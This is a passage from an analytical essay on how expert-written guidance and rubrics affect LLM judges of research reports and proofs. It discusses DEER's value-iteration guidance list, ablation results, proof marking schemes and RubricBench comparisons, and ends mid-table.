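Han and colleagues print one complete list, with 12 elements. The task is to write a research report on when an algorithm called value iteration "converges geometrically". The example is technical, but a reader can check its elements with a little algebra.

Suppose a waterworks decides each month whether to run a pump as it is or overhaul it. The pump is in a state such as "good" or "worn". Each action brings a reward (income minus costs) and leads to a new state with known probabilities. This is a Markov decision process. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward next month is worth 99% of the same reward today. The value of a state, V\*(s), is the total discounted reward the waterworks can expect starting from state s if it always chooses the best action.

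Value iteration calculates V\* by improving a guess. It starts with any guess V₀, such as zero for every state. In each round, it looks for the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, using the previous guess for the future:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Mathematicians write T for the whole operation, so Vₖ₊₁ = TVₖ.

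The simplest case is a pump that never changes state and earns 1 each month. Its true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. Starting from zero, value iteration gives 1, then 1.99, then about 2.97, and slowly approaches 100.

Convergence is geometric if the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round. To see why it does, apply one round to two different guesses, V and W. For any given action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when one subtracts one result from the other. What remains is γ times an average of the differences between V and W, and an average can't be greater than the largest of those differences. Letting each side choose its best action doesn't widen the gap. If ‖V − W‖ stands for the largest difference in any state, then

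‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

An operation with this property is called a contraction. T leaves the true values V\* unchanged, so setting W = V\* shows that each round cuts the largest error by at least 1% when γ = 0.99.

The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one V\* and that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. The theorem requires a complete space of functions, meaning one without gaps, and a contraction that keeps functions within that space. The usual choice is the space of bounded functions, whose values all stay within some fixed limit.

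In shortened form, the list requires the following:

| Element | What the report must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Define a decision process with finitely many states, and the update rule |
| 2 | Prove that the update is a contraction with factor γ |
| 3 | Apply Banach's theorem and show that its conditions hold |
| 4 | Show that bounded rewards of any sign preserve the contraction, and prove that unbounded rewards can violate it |
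| 5 | Derive the error bound ‖Vₖ − V\*‖ ≤ γᵏ/(1 − γ) × ‖V₁ − V₀‖ |
| 6 | Analyse edge cases, such as symmetric and asymmetric reward ranges, zero rewards and unbounded rewards |
| 7 | Prove that the sign and symmetry of rewards don't affect convergence |
| 8 | Discuss rounding, reward scaling and stopping rules, with a case that stops too early or seems slow |
| 9 | Construct a case in which geometric convergence fails |
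| 10 | Explain how γ and the size of the rewards together affect convergence |
| 11 | Give examples in reproducible detail, including the stopping threshold and random seed |
| 12 | Discuss limitations, such as infinite state spaces, and related algorithms |

The prompt mentions rewards, discounting, practical factors, possible failures, examples and limitations, but not contractions, Banach's theorem or the sign of rewards, so those have to come from the specialist.

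### Three faults in an imagined report

A report might correctly state that T is a contraction, cite Banach's theorem and conclude that value iteration converges, but never prove that T is a contraction. An LLM judge could easily accept this, because many texts state the result without proof and nothing in the report looks wrong. DEER's fixed rubric has an item about skipped steps, but it doesn't specify which steps a report on this subject may skip. Element 2 requires the proof, so the judge can look for it and record its omission.

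Suppose the report contains the sentence "Convergence is guaranteed only if rewards are non-negative." This is a domain error. If the pump loses 1 each month instead of earning 1, the guesses are −1, −1.99 and so on, and approach −100 at the same rate as before. The mistake is plausible because some well-known algorithms do have such a condition, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method, which needs non-negative distances. Elements 4 and 7 both contradict the sentence, so even a judge that doesn't know the mathematics can catch the error by comparing the texts.

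A logical leap is harder to catch. Suppose the report describes a calculation with γ = 0.99 and says: "In the last round no value changed by more than 0.01, so the results are accurate to within 0.01." This sounds like common sense. But each later change can be as large as 0.99 times the one before it, so the changes still to come can add up to

(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × 0.01 = γ/(1 − γ) × 0.01 = 99 × 0.01 = 0.99

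The error can be up to 99 times as large as the error stated in the report. For the pump that earns 1 each month, it nearly reaches this limit. The change first drops below 0.01 in round 460, when the guess is about 99.02, so the error is 0.98. It takes 917 rounds to bring the error below 0.01.

The list helps less with this leap than with the other two faults. Element 5 contains the right bound, but in terms of the first change, V₁ − V₀. The judge has to notice that it can treat the second-to-last guess as a new starting point, which turns the formula into a bound based on the last change. Element 8 mentions stopping when the change falls below a threshold and requires a case where rounding or poor scaling causes trouble, but the leap would be wrong even with perfect arithmetic. A more useful element, which a judge could check without deriving anything, would be "The report explains that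 a last change of ε can leave an error of up to γε/(1 − γ)."

### Flaws in the list

Han and colleagues present the list as an illustration and don't discuss its weaknesses. The criticisms below are not theirs, but readers can check them against the mathematics above.

The most visible problem is that the elements overlap. Elements 4 and 7 both require the report to show that the sign and symmetry of rewards don't matter, and element 6 includes symmetry as an edge case. Unbounded rewards appear in elements 4 and 6 and as one of the options in element 9. The elements probably overlap because the original exam question was about which range of rewards guarantees convergence, and the specialist kept returning to it.

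Overlapping elements distort DEER's scores even though the elements have no weights. On coverage items, the judge counts unmet requirements. One core gap caps the score at 6, and several cap it at 4. If a report omits the sign of rewards, the judge may count that single gap two or three times. RubricBench's final pass removes overlapping criteria to prevent this, and DEER's reviewers were also supposed to look for redundancies.

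Many elements also combine several demands. Element 8 covers rounding, scaling, stopping rules and a worked case, so the judge has to decide how to treat a report that covers only three of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only one constraint per item. Element 11 has a different weakness. The prompt calls for illustrative examples but not computer simulations, and an example worked out by hand has no random seed. This looks like optional content, which the second of DEER's three checks should remove.

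Element 4 contains a more serious mistake. It requires the report to prove that unbounded rewards can violate the contraction condition. But the rewards cancel out in the proof above, so the inequality holds whether or not they are bounded.

T can turn a bounded function into an unbounded one. For example, there could be infinitely many states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where state n pays n every month and never changes. Starting from V₀ = 0, one round gives V₁(n) = n, which has no upper limit, so Banach's theorem no longer applies in the space of bounded functions. The inequality still holds for any two guesses that are a finite distance apart. In each state, the error even shrinks by exactly 1% per round. After k rounds it is n × γᵏ/(1 − γ), which goes to zero for every n but has no upper limit across all the states.

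The rest of the list doesn't support a charitable reading of element 4, in which "contraction condition" covers everything that Banach's theorem requires of T, including that it stays within the space. On that reading, element 4 would be correct but badly worded. But in element 3 the theorem's conditions are completeness and the contraction property, and the requirement that T stay within the space appears nowhere in the list.

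Element 1 adds a further difficulty because it requires a process with finitely many states and ties all later analysis to that framework. If there are also finitely many actions, there are only finitely many rewards r(s, a), and one of them must be the largest, so rewards can't be unbounded. The report therefore has to leave the framework of element 1 to do what element 4 requires.

These points could affect a report's grade. A careful report would explain that the inequality still holds and that T may leave the space. A judge that follows element 4 literally would mark the requirement as unmet and could give the report no more than 6 on the rubric items concerned. A weaker report that repeats the error would pass. A knowledgeable judge might notice the problem, but its prompt forbids judgments outside the rubric and the guidance.

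### Why a second reader might miss the error

Element 4 passes all three of DEER's checks. It is detailed, and a judge can look for the proof it requires. It isn't a matter of style, and it answers the part of the prompt about the role of rewards. A conscientious reviewer following the procedure could approve it.

The error is also close to something true. Textbook proofs that value iteration converges usually assume bounded rewards to get a contraction, so it is easy to conclude, wrongly, that unbounded rewards break the contraction. Unbounded rewards do cause trouble, but for a different reason. Someone who uses value iteration in practice may never have needed to know that reason, since a process that a computer can store in a table has finitely many rewards, which are therefore bounded.

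Repeating the claim that unbounded rewards threaten convergence may also make it more convincing. A reviewer checking the elements for consistency will find the claim in elements 4, 6 and 9, but one person wrote all three, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

The other benchmarks' methods might not have caught the error either. Two independent writers could have learned the same shortcut from the same books, and a senior reviewer would then see that they agreed. A trial run like *DRACO*'s checks for scores that are too high, but this error tends to lower the scores of good reports. RubricBench's spot checks on model answers are more likely to catch it, because a reviewer who sees an excellent answer fail an element has a reason to recheck that element.

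A remedy that takes less work would be to add a fourth check, on whether each element is true. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that specialists noticed far more invented citation details once these were on their checklist, and reviewers of guidance may need a similar reminder. The check would work best if reviewers had to do part of the task instead of just reading the guidance. For example, a reviewer who tried to write the proof required by element 4 would see the rewards cancel in the second line.

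## What happens when guidance is added to an LLM judge

After a second specialist approves a guidance list, Han and colleagues place it in the judge's prompt, below the task and the report. The judge scores each item in DEER's fixed rubric with a whole number from 1 to 10, or "N/A" if the report contains nothing to assess. Some items refer to the guidance directly, such as one on completeness that requires the report to include everything the task and the guidance call for. The judge must treat an element as missing if the report explains it less fully than the guidance requires. Other items don't mention the guidance, such as the one about whether the introduction presents the topic and its significance, but the judge must still apply any relevant part of the list.

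Of the 101 items, 66 measure coverage and 35 measure quality. For a coverage item, the judge works out which elements the item requires, marks each as present or missing, sorts the missing ones into core gaps and minor omissions, and turns the result into a score. A report that never mentions lead pipes should therefore lose coverage marks. For a quality item, the judge assesses only what the report contains, so a report should lose marks for bad advice about fish but not for omissions. The value iteration list doesn't mark any element as core or minor, so the judge has to decide how serious each gap is, although the specialist could probably judge that better.

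### How averaging shrinks an omission

Suppose the report on chloramine leaves out lead and one other core element. One of DEER's criteria is whether a report includes all required elements and presents each clearly. It has two coverage items and two quality items. The judge gives 4 for including the required elements, since several core gaps rule out anything higher. It gives 8 on the other coverage item, because each major part of the request has a substantial paragraph, and 8 on both quality items, because what the report does contain is good. Then

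coverage = (4 + 8) / 2 = 6

quality = (8 + 8) / 2 = 8

criterion = (6 + 8) / 2 = 7

Without the gaps, the criterion score would have been 8, so a serious omission lowers the score by one point. The loss shrinks as criteria are averaged into a sub-dimension (here Completeness) and three sub-dimensions are averaged into Request Fulfillment, one of five dimensions of report quality. Even if this were the only criterion under Completeness, Request Fulfillment would fall by 1/3 of a point and the average of the five dimensions by 1/15, or about 0.07. The loss would be larger only if the judge also deducted points under other criteria for the same gap.

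A judge could use the list to find a fault it would otherwise have missed and still rank the reports as before. This matters for the experiment below, which compares averaged scores with experts' scores.

### Four versions of the judge

Han and colleagues tested the guidance with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. They used 15 tasks with three reports each, and two subject specialists rated every report. The five judge models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model first gave only an overall score, then scored the broad dimensions, then the 101 items, and finally the 101 items with the guidance in the prompt.

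The version that Han and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 has slightly different figures from an earlier version. All the figures are averages over the five judges except Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among the judges and is the same in both versions.

| What the judge used | Pearson's r with experts, earlier | Pearson's r, ICML | Pairwise agreement with experts, earlier | Pairwise agreement, ICML | Alpha among judges |
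|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 101 items | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 101 items and guidance | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The judges did best with the guidance on every measure in both versions. The guidance also seems to have narrowed the differences between judges. In the earlier version, the standard deviation of pairwise agreement across the five judges fell from 0.08 with the items alone to 0.03 with the guidance.

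The ICML version adds a condition in which the judges had the guidance but not the 101 items. Pairwise agreement was 0.764, almost the same as with the items alone (0.760) or the broad dimensions (0.77). In this experiment, the guidance and the items improved on the broad dimensions only when used together.

### Why finer items alone did not help

Splitting broad dimensions into 101 items specifies what a judge should check but adds no knowledge of the subject. If the judge lacks knowledge of what a report on chloramine should contain, "all required elements" is no easier to apply than "completeness". Its scores would be guesses in either case, and guessing on 101 items isn't necessarily better than guessing on five. Han and colleagues similarly explain that the guidance supplies cues from the field that a non-expert may overlook.

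The alpha column supports this. Broad criteria leave judges free to attend to different parts of a report. Fixed items were written partly to prevent that, but they raised alpha only from 0.32 to 0.33. This suggests that the judges disagreed mostly because they differed on what an item demands in a particular subject, which the guidance specifies, rather than because they attended to different parts of the report.

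Another possible explanation is that many items concern structure, style and ethics, where Han and colleagues found that most systems already score well. If three reports barely differ on these items, including those scores in the average mostly adds noise to the ranking. And unless Han and colleagues reworded the items that refer to the guidance, the judges in the third condition were scoring some items against guidance they didn't have.

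The guidance may have had so little effect without the items because the items and their scoring rules provide a procedure. A judge has to act on the list if it must mark each element as present or missing and can't give a high score when a core element is missing. If it only reads the list and then gives a general score, it can notice a gap and still score the answer highly. But the experiment is small enough that chance could also have produced this pattern.

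### Eighteen comparisons

Each of the 15 tasks has three reports, which form three pairs, so there are 45 pairs in total and the five judges make 225 comparisons with the experts. The averages in the ICML version correspond to 171 agreements when the judges had the items alone, 172 when they had the guidance alone and 189 when they had both. Adding the guidance to the items therefore produced a net gain of 18 agreements, or 3.6 of the 45 pairs for the average judge.

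All five judges ranked the same reports, so the 225 observations aren't independent. Even if the 45 pairs were independent, an agreement rate of 0.8 would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 45), or about 0.06, while the improvement is 0.08. Comparing the two conditions pair by pair would be more precise than this suggests, but the three pairs within each task share reports, which reduces the precision.

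The correlations are even weaker evidence, because Han and colleagues computed them over only three reports per task. If a judge's and an expert's scores for three reports were unrelated and normally distributed, Pearson's r would still be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. Averaging over 15 tasks reduces this noise, but a rise from 0.64 to 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

Two prompt changes unrelated to subject knowledge also lowered agreement for DEER's judge, which normally sees a written description of what each band of scores means. Removing these descriptions lowered pairwise agreement from 0.840 to 0.796, a difference of ten comparisons. This was more than half the drop caused by removing the guidance. Using a five-point scale instead of a ten-point one lowered agreement to 0.809, a difference of seven comparisons.

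All this makes the size of the effect uncertain, but its direction is fairly believable because pairwise agreement, both correlations and consistency among judges all improved. Guidance also seems unlikely to have simply led judges to reward longer reports, which have more room to cover a list of required elements. Across 800 reports, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and average quality score (Pearson's r = −0.02, Spearman's ρ = 0.10).

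### What the ablation leaves open

Even if the improvement is real, it might not come from the specialists' knowledge. The judges had either a specialist's list or no list. Any list about the right subject, including one written by a language model, might have helped as much by making the judge read more carefully. A control with a list for a different task would also have shown how much of the effect comes from the prompt's length and strictness.

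Han and colleagues also didn't count the faults that judges found. They argue that guidance helps judges detect errors and omissions, but they measured how well the judges' scores matched those of experts. A judge's scores could move closer to the experts' because it noticed the missing lead pipes, or because it gave lower scores to reports that merely look thorough. To tell which happened, researchers could plant known faults in reports and count how many the judge mentions with and without the guidance.

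The closest experiment to a test of expert-written guidance is Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes. Their judge caught far more omissions, without more false alarms, when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, though no specialist wrote that list.

People also find more faults when they have a list, as the ten specialists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' second group did. But all ten had already gone through the answers once before they saw the list, and some might have found more on a second reading without it. Measuring how many would have done so requires a comparison group that rereads the answers without a list.

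### Agreement among judges

The rise in alpha from 0.33 to 0.55 is the largest change in the last step of the ablation. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated, rose from 0.58 to 0.74. DEER's scores therefore depend less on the choice of judge. But giving five judges the same instructions should make them agree more whether or not the instructions are right. If all five followed the mistaken element on unbounded rewards in the value iteration list, they would agree with each other and mark down the same good reports.

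In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement among LLM judges can differ from their agreement with people. Three people and five models rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages on three criteria.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
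| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The figures are correlations between individual raters. On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as the human raters did, but they agreed much less with the human raters. The judges seem to have shared a standard that the human raters didn't hold. Averaging more judges didn't solve the problem, and by extrapolation, even an unlimited number of them would match the human ratings less well than another person would.

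In contrast, the judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality, which depends on whether an answer meets constraints that a reader can verify. This is indirect evidence for guidance, which turns a vague criterion like "completeness" into statements that a judge can verify. However, the result comes from a single verifiable criterion, and the judges had no list of such statements.

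### Does 0.84 beat an expert?

With the guidance, DEER's judges agreed with the experts on 84% of pairs, while the two experts agreed with each other on 79%. Han and colleagues compared each judge with the average of the two experts, but compared the experts with each other. An average is easier to agree with than a single expert, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judges are better than an expert.

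Suppose one expert gives two reports 8 and 6, and the other gives them 6 and 7. The experts disagree about which is better, but the reports' average scores are 7 and 6.5, so a judge that prefers the first report gets full credit for agreeing with the average. A judge that always reproduced the average would score 1.00 against it on the reports where the experts scored 0.79 against each other.

Averaging helps because it cancels some of each rater's personal quirks. If the raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a simple formula gives the size of the advantage. Let r be a judge's correlation with a single rater, and let ρ be the correlation between two raters. The judge's correlation with the average of n raters is then

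r × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

The formula matches Mukherjee and colleagues' data on task quality. With r = 0.418, ρ = 0.474 and n = 3, it gives 0.519, which is the correlation they measured between the judges and the three-rater average. That figure is above the human one of 0.474, but the fair comparison uses the judges' correlation with a single rater, 0.418, which is below it.

For DEER, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with each other. A third expert of the same quality should therefore reach a correlation of about 0.81 × √(2 / 1.81), or 0.85, with the average of the two. The judges reached 0.73. If we also assume that the scores are normally distributed, a third expert would agree with the average on about 81% of pairs instead of 79%. The judges' 84% is higher by roughly one pair in 45. The judges are therefore clearly below an expert on correlation and level with one on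 pairwise agreement, and neither measure shows that they are better.

Judges can be compared fairly with human raters without a formula. Mukherjee and colleagues held out one of three raters at a time, then measured how well that person and the judges each correlated with the average of the other two. On task quality, the correlation was about 0.55 for the held-out person and 0.49 for the judges. DEER has only two raters per report, but Han and colleagues could still use their existing ratings to compare each judge with each expert separately.

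### Marking schemes for proofs

Competition mathematics provides a larger test of the same idea, since its graders have long used a marking scheme for each problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 145 problems from six competitions and had each of three models write a proof for every problem. Five people with strong records in such competitions graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. More than one of them graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores on those proofs were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

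A marking scheme resembles expert guidance but assigns points to each step. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme awards 2 points for showing that two related polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same place, and 2 points for proving the lemma that completes the argument. A proof with a flawed lemma gets at most 5 points. A minor gap loses 1 point, and merely stating a theorem earns none. The scheme therefore specifies how many points to deduct for a logical leap, which DEER's guidance doesn't do.

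Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the judge's score and the human score.

| Judge | No aid | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
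| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme reduced every judge's error by more than a third, well beyond the margin of error, and helped every judge more than a reference solution did. This makes sense because a correct proof shows what earns full marks but not how many marks an incomplete proof should get.

Adding the reference solution to the scheme made GPT-4o clearly less accurate. For the other five judges, the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error, and only o3 did better with both. Adding the reference raised all six judges' scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average, perhaps because a judge that has a complete proof fills in gaps in the one it is grading. With the scheme alone, o3 was slightly too harsh, so the increase brought its scores closer to the human ones, while most of the other judges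 were already too generous.

Without any aid, all six judges overrated the proofs, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points. The aids did more than make the judges stricter. Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with no aid and with both aids. Without the aids, o3 had trouble telling how far a proof had got. It gave poor proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too many on average, but gave good proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than it did with the aids.

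### Better scores and better rankings

A judge can give more accurate scores without ranking answers much better. Ma and colleagues also measured ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge and the experts put the proofs for a problem in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The scheme raised tau only from 0.44 to 0.48 for o3, but from 0.10 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1. The strongest judge, o3, already ranked the proofs moderately well without the scheme, and the scheme mainly made its scores more accurate.

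DEER's ablation could not have detected this kind of gain, because it used pairwise agreement, which depends only on order, and Pearson's r, which stays the same if a judge scores every report two points too high. If guidance mostly stops judges from overrating reports, as the marking schemes did for o3, DEER's figures understate the value of guidance. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a report is good enough rather than which of three is best.

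The schemes also helped the judge choose among many answers. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, people graded all 464, and the judge tried to pick the best proof for each problem. Ma and colleagues ran o3 as the judge five times with both a scheme and a reference solution, and took the median score. The proofs it chose earned 4.14 points on average, compared with 4.62 if it had always chosen the best one. Without a scheme or reference solution, o3 chose much worse proofs.

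### Whose scheme?

The proof experiment overstates what a judge would gain from a grading scheme in ordinary use, because the human graders had used the same schemes. A scheme contains many decisions that another competent person might make differently, such as whether to deduct 2 points or 3 for a flawed lemma. A judge given these decisions will match the human scores better even if it understands the proof no better.

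Ma and colleagues checked this by generating new schemes, once with the same model and prompt and once with a different model. In both cases o3's scores were further from the human ones. A second scheme from the same model and prompt should be about as good as the first on average, so agreement probably fell because o3 no longer shared the graders' decisions. The same thing can happen in any study where human raters have read the list they are helping to test.

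Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than an expert, wrote these schemes from reference solutions, so human knowledge came in mainly through the solutions. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that task-specific criteria help a judge, but it provides little evidence about whether an expert has to write them.

The weakest judges gained most. The scheme reduced DeepSeek-R1's error by 1.5 points and o3's by 0.6. All six models are now old. A current model that can solve most of these problems by itself would probably gain less in spotting mistakes, but it would still need instructions on how the graders divide the seven points.

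### How strictly to follow the list

Even with both aids, o3 made some large errors. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs were off by two points or more. It sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though their central claims were false. A marking scheme can thus mislead a judge into rewarding a proof that only appears to complete the required steps. o3 also treated fatal errors as minor gaps. When it was too harsh, it had often penalised one flaw twice or demanded justification for trivial steps.

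How strictly the judge was told to follow the scheme also mattered. o3's error was 0.96 with flexible instructions, which let it give equal credit for valid alternative steps, and 1.10 with strict instructions to penalise any deviation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict instructions (1.23 against 1.34 and 1.27 against 1.37, respectively), which reduced their tendency to be too generous. Flexibility may help a strong judge that can recognise valid alternatives, but lead a weaker one to accept arguments that only resemble them.

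Other work on grading proofs mostly favours flexibility. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a 2025 paper on training and testing proof graders, one prompt describes the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". Human graders had similar flexibility in *QEDBENCH* (2026), where 48 experts graded university-level proofs with a rubric adapted to each problem but were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference solution.

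The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper describing the MathArena evaluation platform, ranks mathematical validity first, the constraints of the problem second, and the marking scheme third. DEER's prompt puts the guidance first. Under MathArena's order, a judge that follows the proof could give full credit to a report that correctly contradicts the list on unbounded rewards.

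## Guidance written by experts compared with guidance written by models

Neither DEER's ablation nor the experiment on proofs shows whether an expert has to write the criteria. The ablation compared a specialist's list with no list, and in the proof experiment a model wrote the marking schemes. A direct test keeps the judge the same and changes only the source of its criteria.

### The same judges with three sources of criteria

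Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on RubricBench. For each of its 1,147 pairs of answers, a judge had to pick the one people had preferred, so guessing gives 50%. Seven models judged the pairs under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves from the instruction, and with the human-written rubric. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Human minus own | No rubric |
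|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |

Most judges gained only a few points from rubrics they wrote themselves, while the human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini did worst with the human rubrics, but still far better than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own. Differences this large can't be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of at most 1.5 points.

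The gap was especially wide on safety, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on 25% of pairs with its own rubrics and 91% with the human ones. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model's criteria seem to have favoured the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the human rubrics specify when an assistant should refuse, a requirement that model-written rubrics often omit.

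### What the models' rubrics missed

Zhang and colleagues also compared model-generated rubrics with human-written ones item by item. The five generation methods they tried recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human criterion. They call these unmatched items hallucinations, but some may be correct though unnecessary, or may be good points that the annotators missed. CheckEval, the method that recovered the largest share of the human criteria, starts from general criteria that people chose.

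One user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wanted it "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required an answer to admit this, define which queries it supports, and write code for those. The model's rubric required the code to handle all the cases and to use a specific library that the user hadn't asked for. It favoured a partial converter that falsely claimed to be complete, while the human rubric favoured an answer that explained the problem and offered a limited version.

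In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

Extra computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. When Gemini-3-Flash revised its rubric, its accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. But two randomly chosen items from the human rubric brought Gemini-3-Flash to 75.4%, and eight brought it to 85.3%. Models probably miss the same kinds of criteria each time, because further samples should fill the gaps if the omissions were random.

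### Pairs chosen to mislead judges

RubricBench exaggerates how much a human rubric would help in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. They kept a pair if the instruction had complex requirements, if the worse answer looked better, or if a group of judge models made at least two kinds of error when reasoning about it. The worse answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. This explains how two judges without a rubric could score about 40%, which is worse than guessing, since they tended to choose the more impressive answer.

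To see how much selection matters, suppose that one in five ordinary pairs is this difficult. A human rubric raises accuracy from 60% to 85% on those pairs, but only from 90% to 92% on the rest. The overall gain is then

0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6 points

The invented numbers only show that a gap of 25 points on RubricBench is compatible with a much smaller one elsewhere.

Model-written criteria can also work better on ordinary requests. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house language model and the judge used to test it. Adding automatically generated criteria raised the judge's agreement with experts from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.68 on summarisation and from 0.49 to 0.79 on content generation. These figures come from two different prompt formats, so they may partly reflect picking the best format for each task.

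Most RubricBench tasks don't need a specialist. A layperson can tell, for example, that a savings calculation needs an interest rate. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, and science and mathematics 23.8%. When Gemini-3-Flash used human rubrics instead of its own, it improved more on chat (54.4% to 82.1%) than on science and mathematics (65.2% to 84.4%). The benchmark therefore mainly shows that models misjudge what people want from an answer, and is weaker evidence that they lack expert knowledge.

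### Learning criteria from people's choices

A later result on the same benchmark supports this reading. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models write poor rubrics because the models describe good answers in general. Two close answers may both be clear and complete, so a useful criterion has to tell them apart.

Sun and colleagues started with about 36,600 examples of people preferring one answer to another. A model proposed criteria that could explain each choice, and a program learned how important each criterion is and which prompts it suits. The program then looked for pairs of answers it still ranked wrongly or with little confidence, and the model proposed more criteria for them. The program also trained on new answers that a model wrote to be plausible but slightly worse than the preferred ones.

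For a new task, the program picks six criteria from the resulting bank, using only the prompt. It combines the judge's verdicts on two answers as

F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ measures how strongly criterion i favours the first answer over the second (from −1.25 to 1.25), wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to prompt x. The first answer wins if F is positive. Suppose accuracy has relevance 0.6 and importance 2, and favours the first answer by 1.25. Brevity has relevance 0.4 and importance 1, and favours the second answer by the same amount. Then F = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the more accurate answer wins.

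With these criteria, which did not require anyone to write rubrics for individual tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics and 59.0% using its own.

People still supplied the preferences, which come from HelpSteer3, a dataset that is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the test, so copying is unlikely, but the criteria may fit the tastes of the same group of raters. The largest remaining gap was on safety, where the learned criteria scored 83.8% and the human ones 92.5%, a difference of only about seven pairs out of 80.

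A bank of reusable criteria, like a fixed rubric, can't contain every fact that matters for a single task. Reusable criteria still almost matched the human rubrics, so the human advantage on RubricBench probably came from priorities that apply to many tasks and that a model can learn.

### Reference answers in finance

Finance is a better test of specialist knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared reference answers written by people with those written by the judge itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the older benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues tested reference-guided judging.

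Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human graders marked each of the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five judge models then judged the answers with no reference, their own reference or the human one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the graders (kappa) on one of the two tasks, picking the correct answer from a pair.

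| Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
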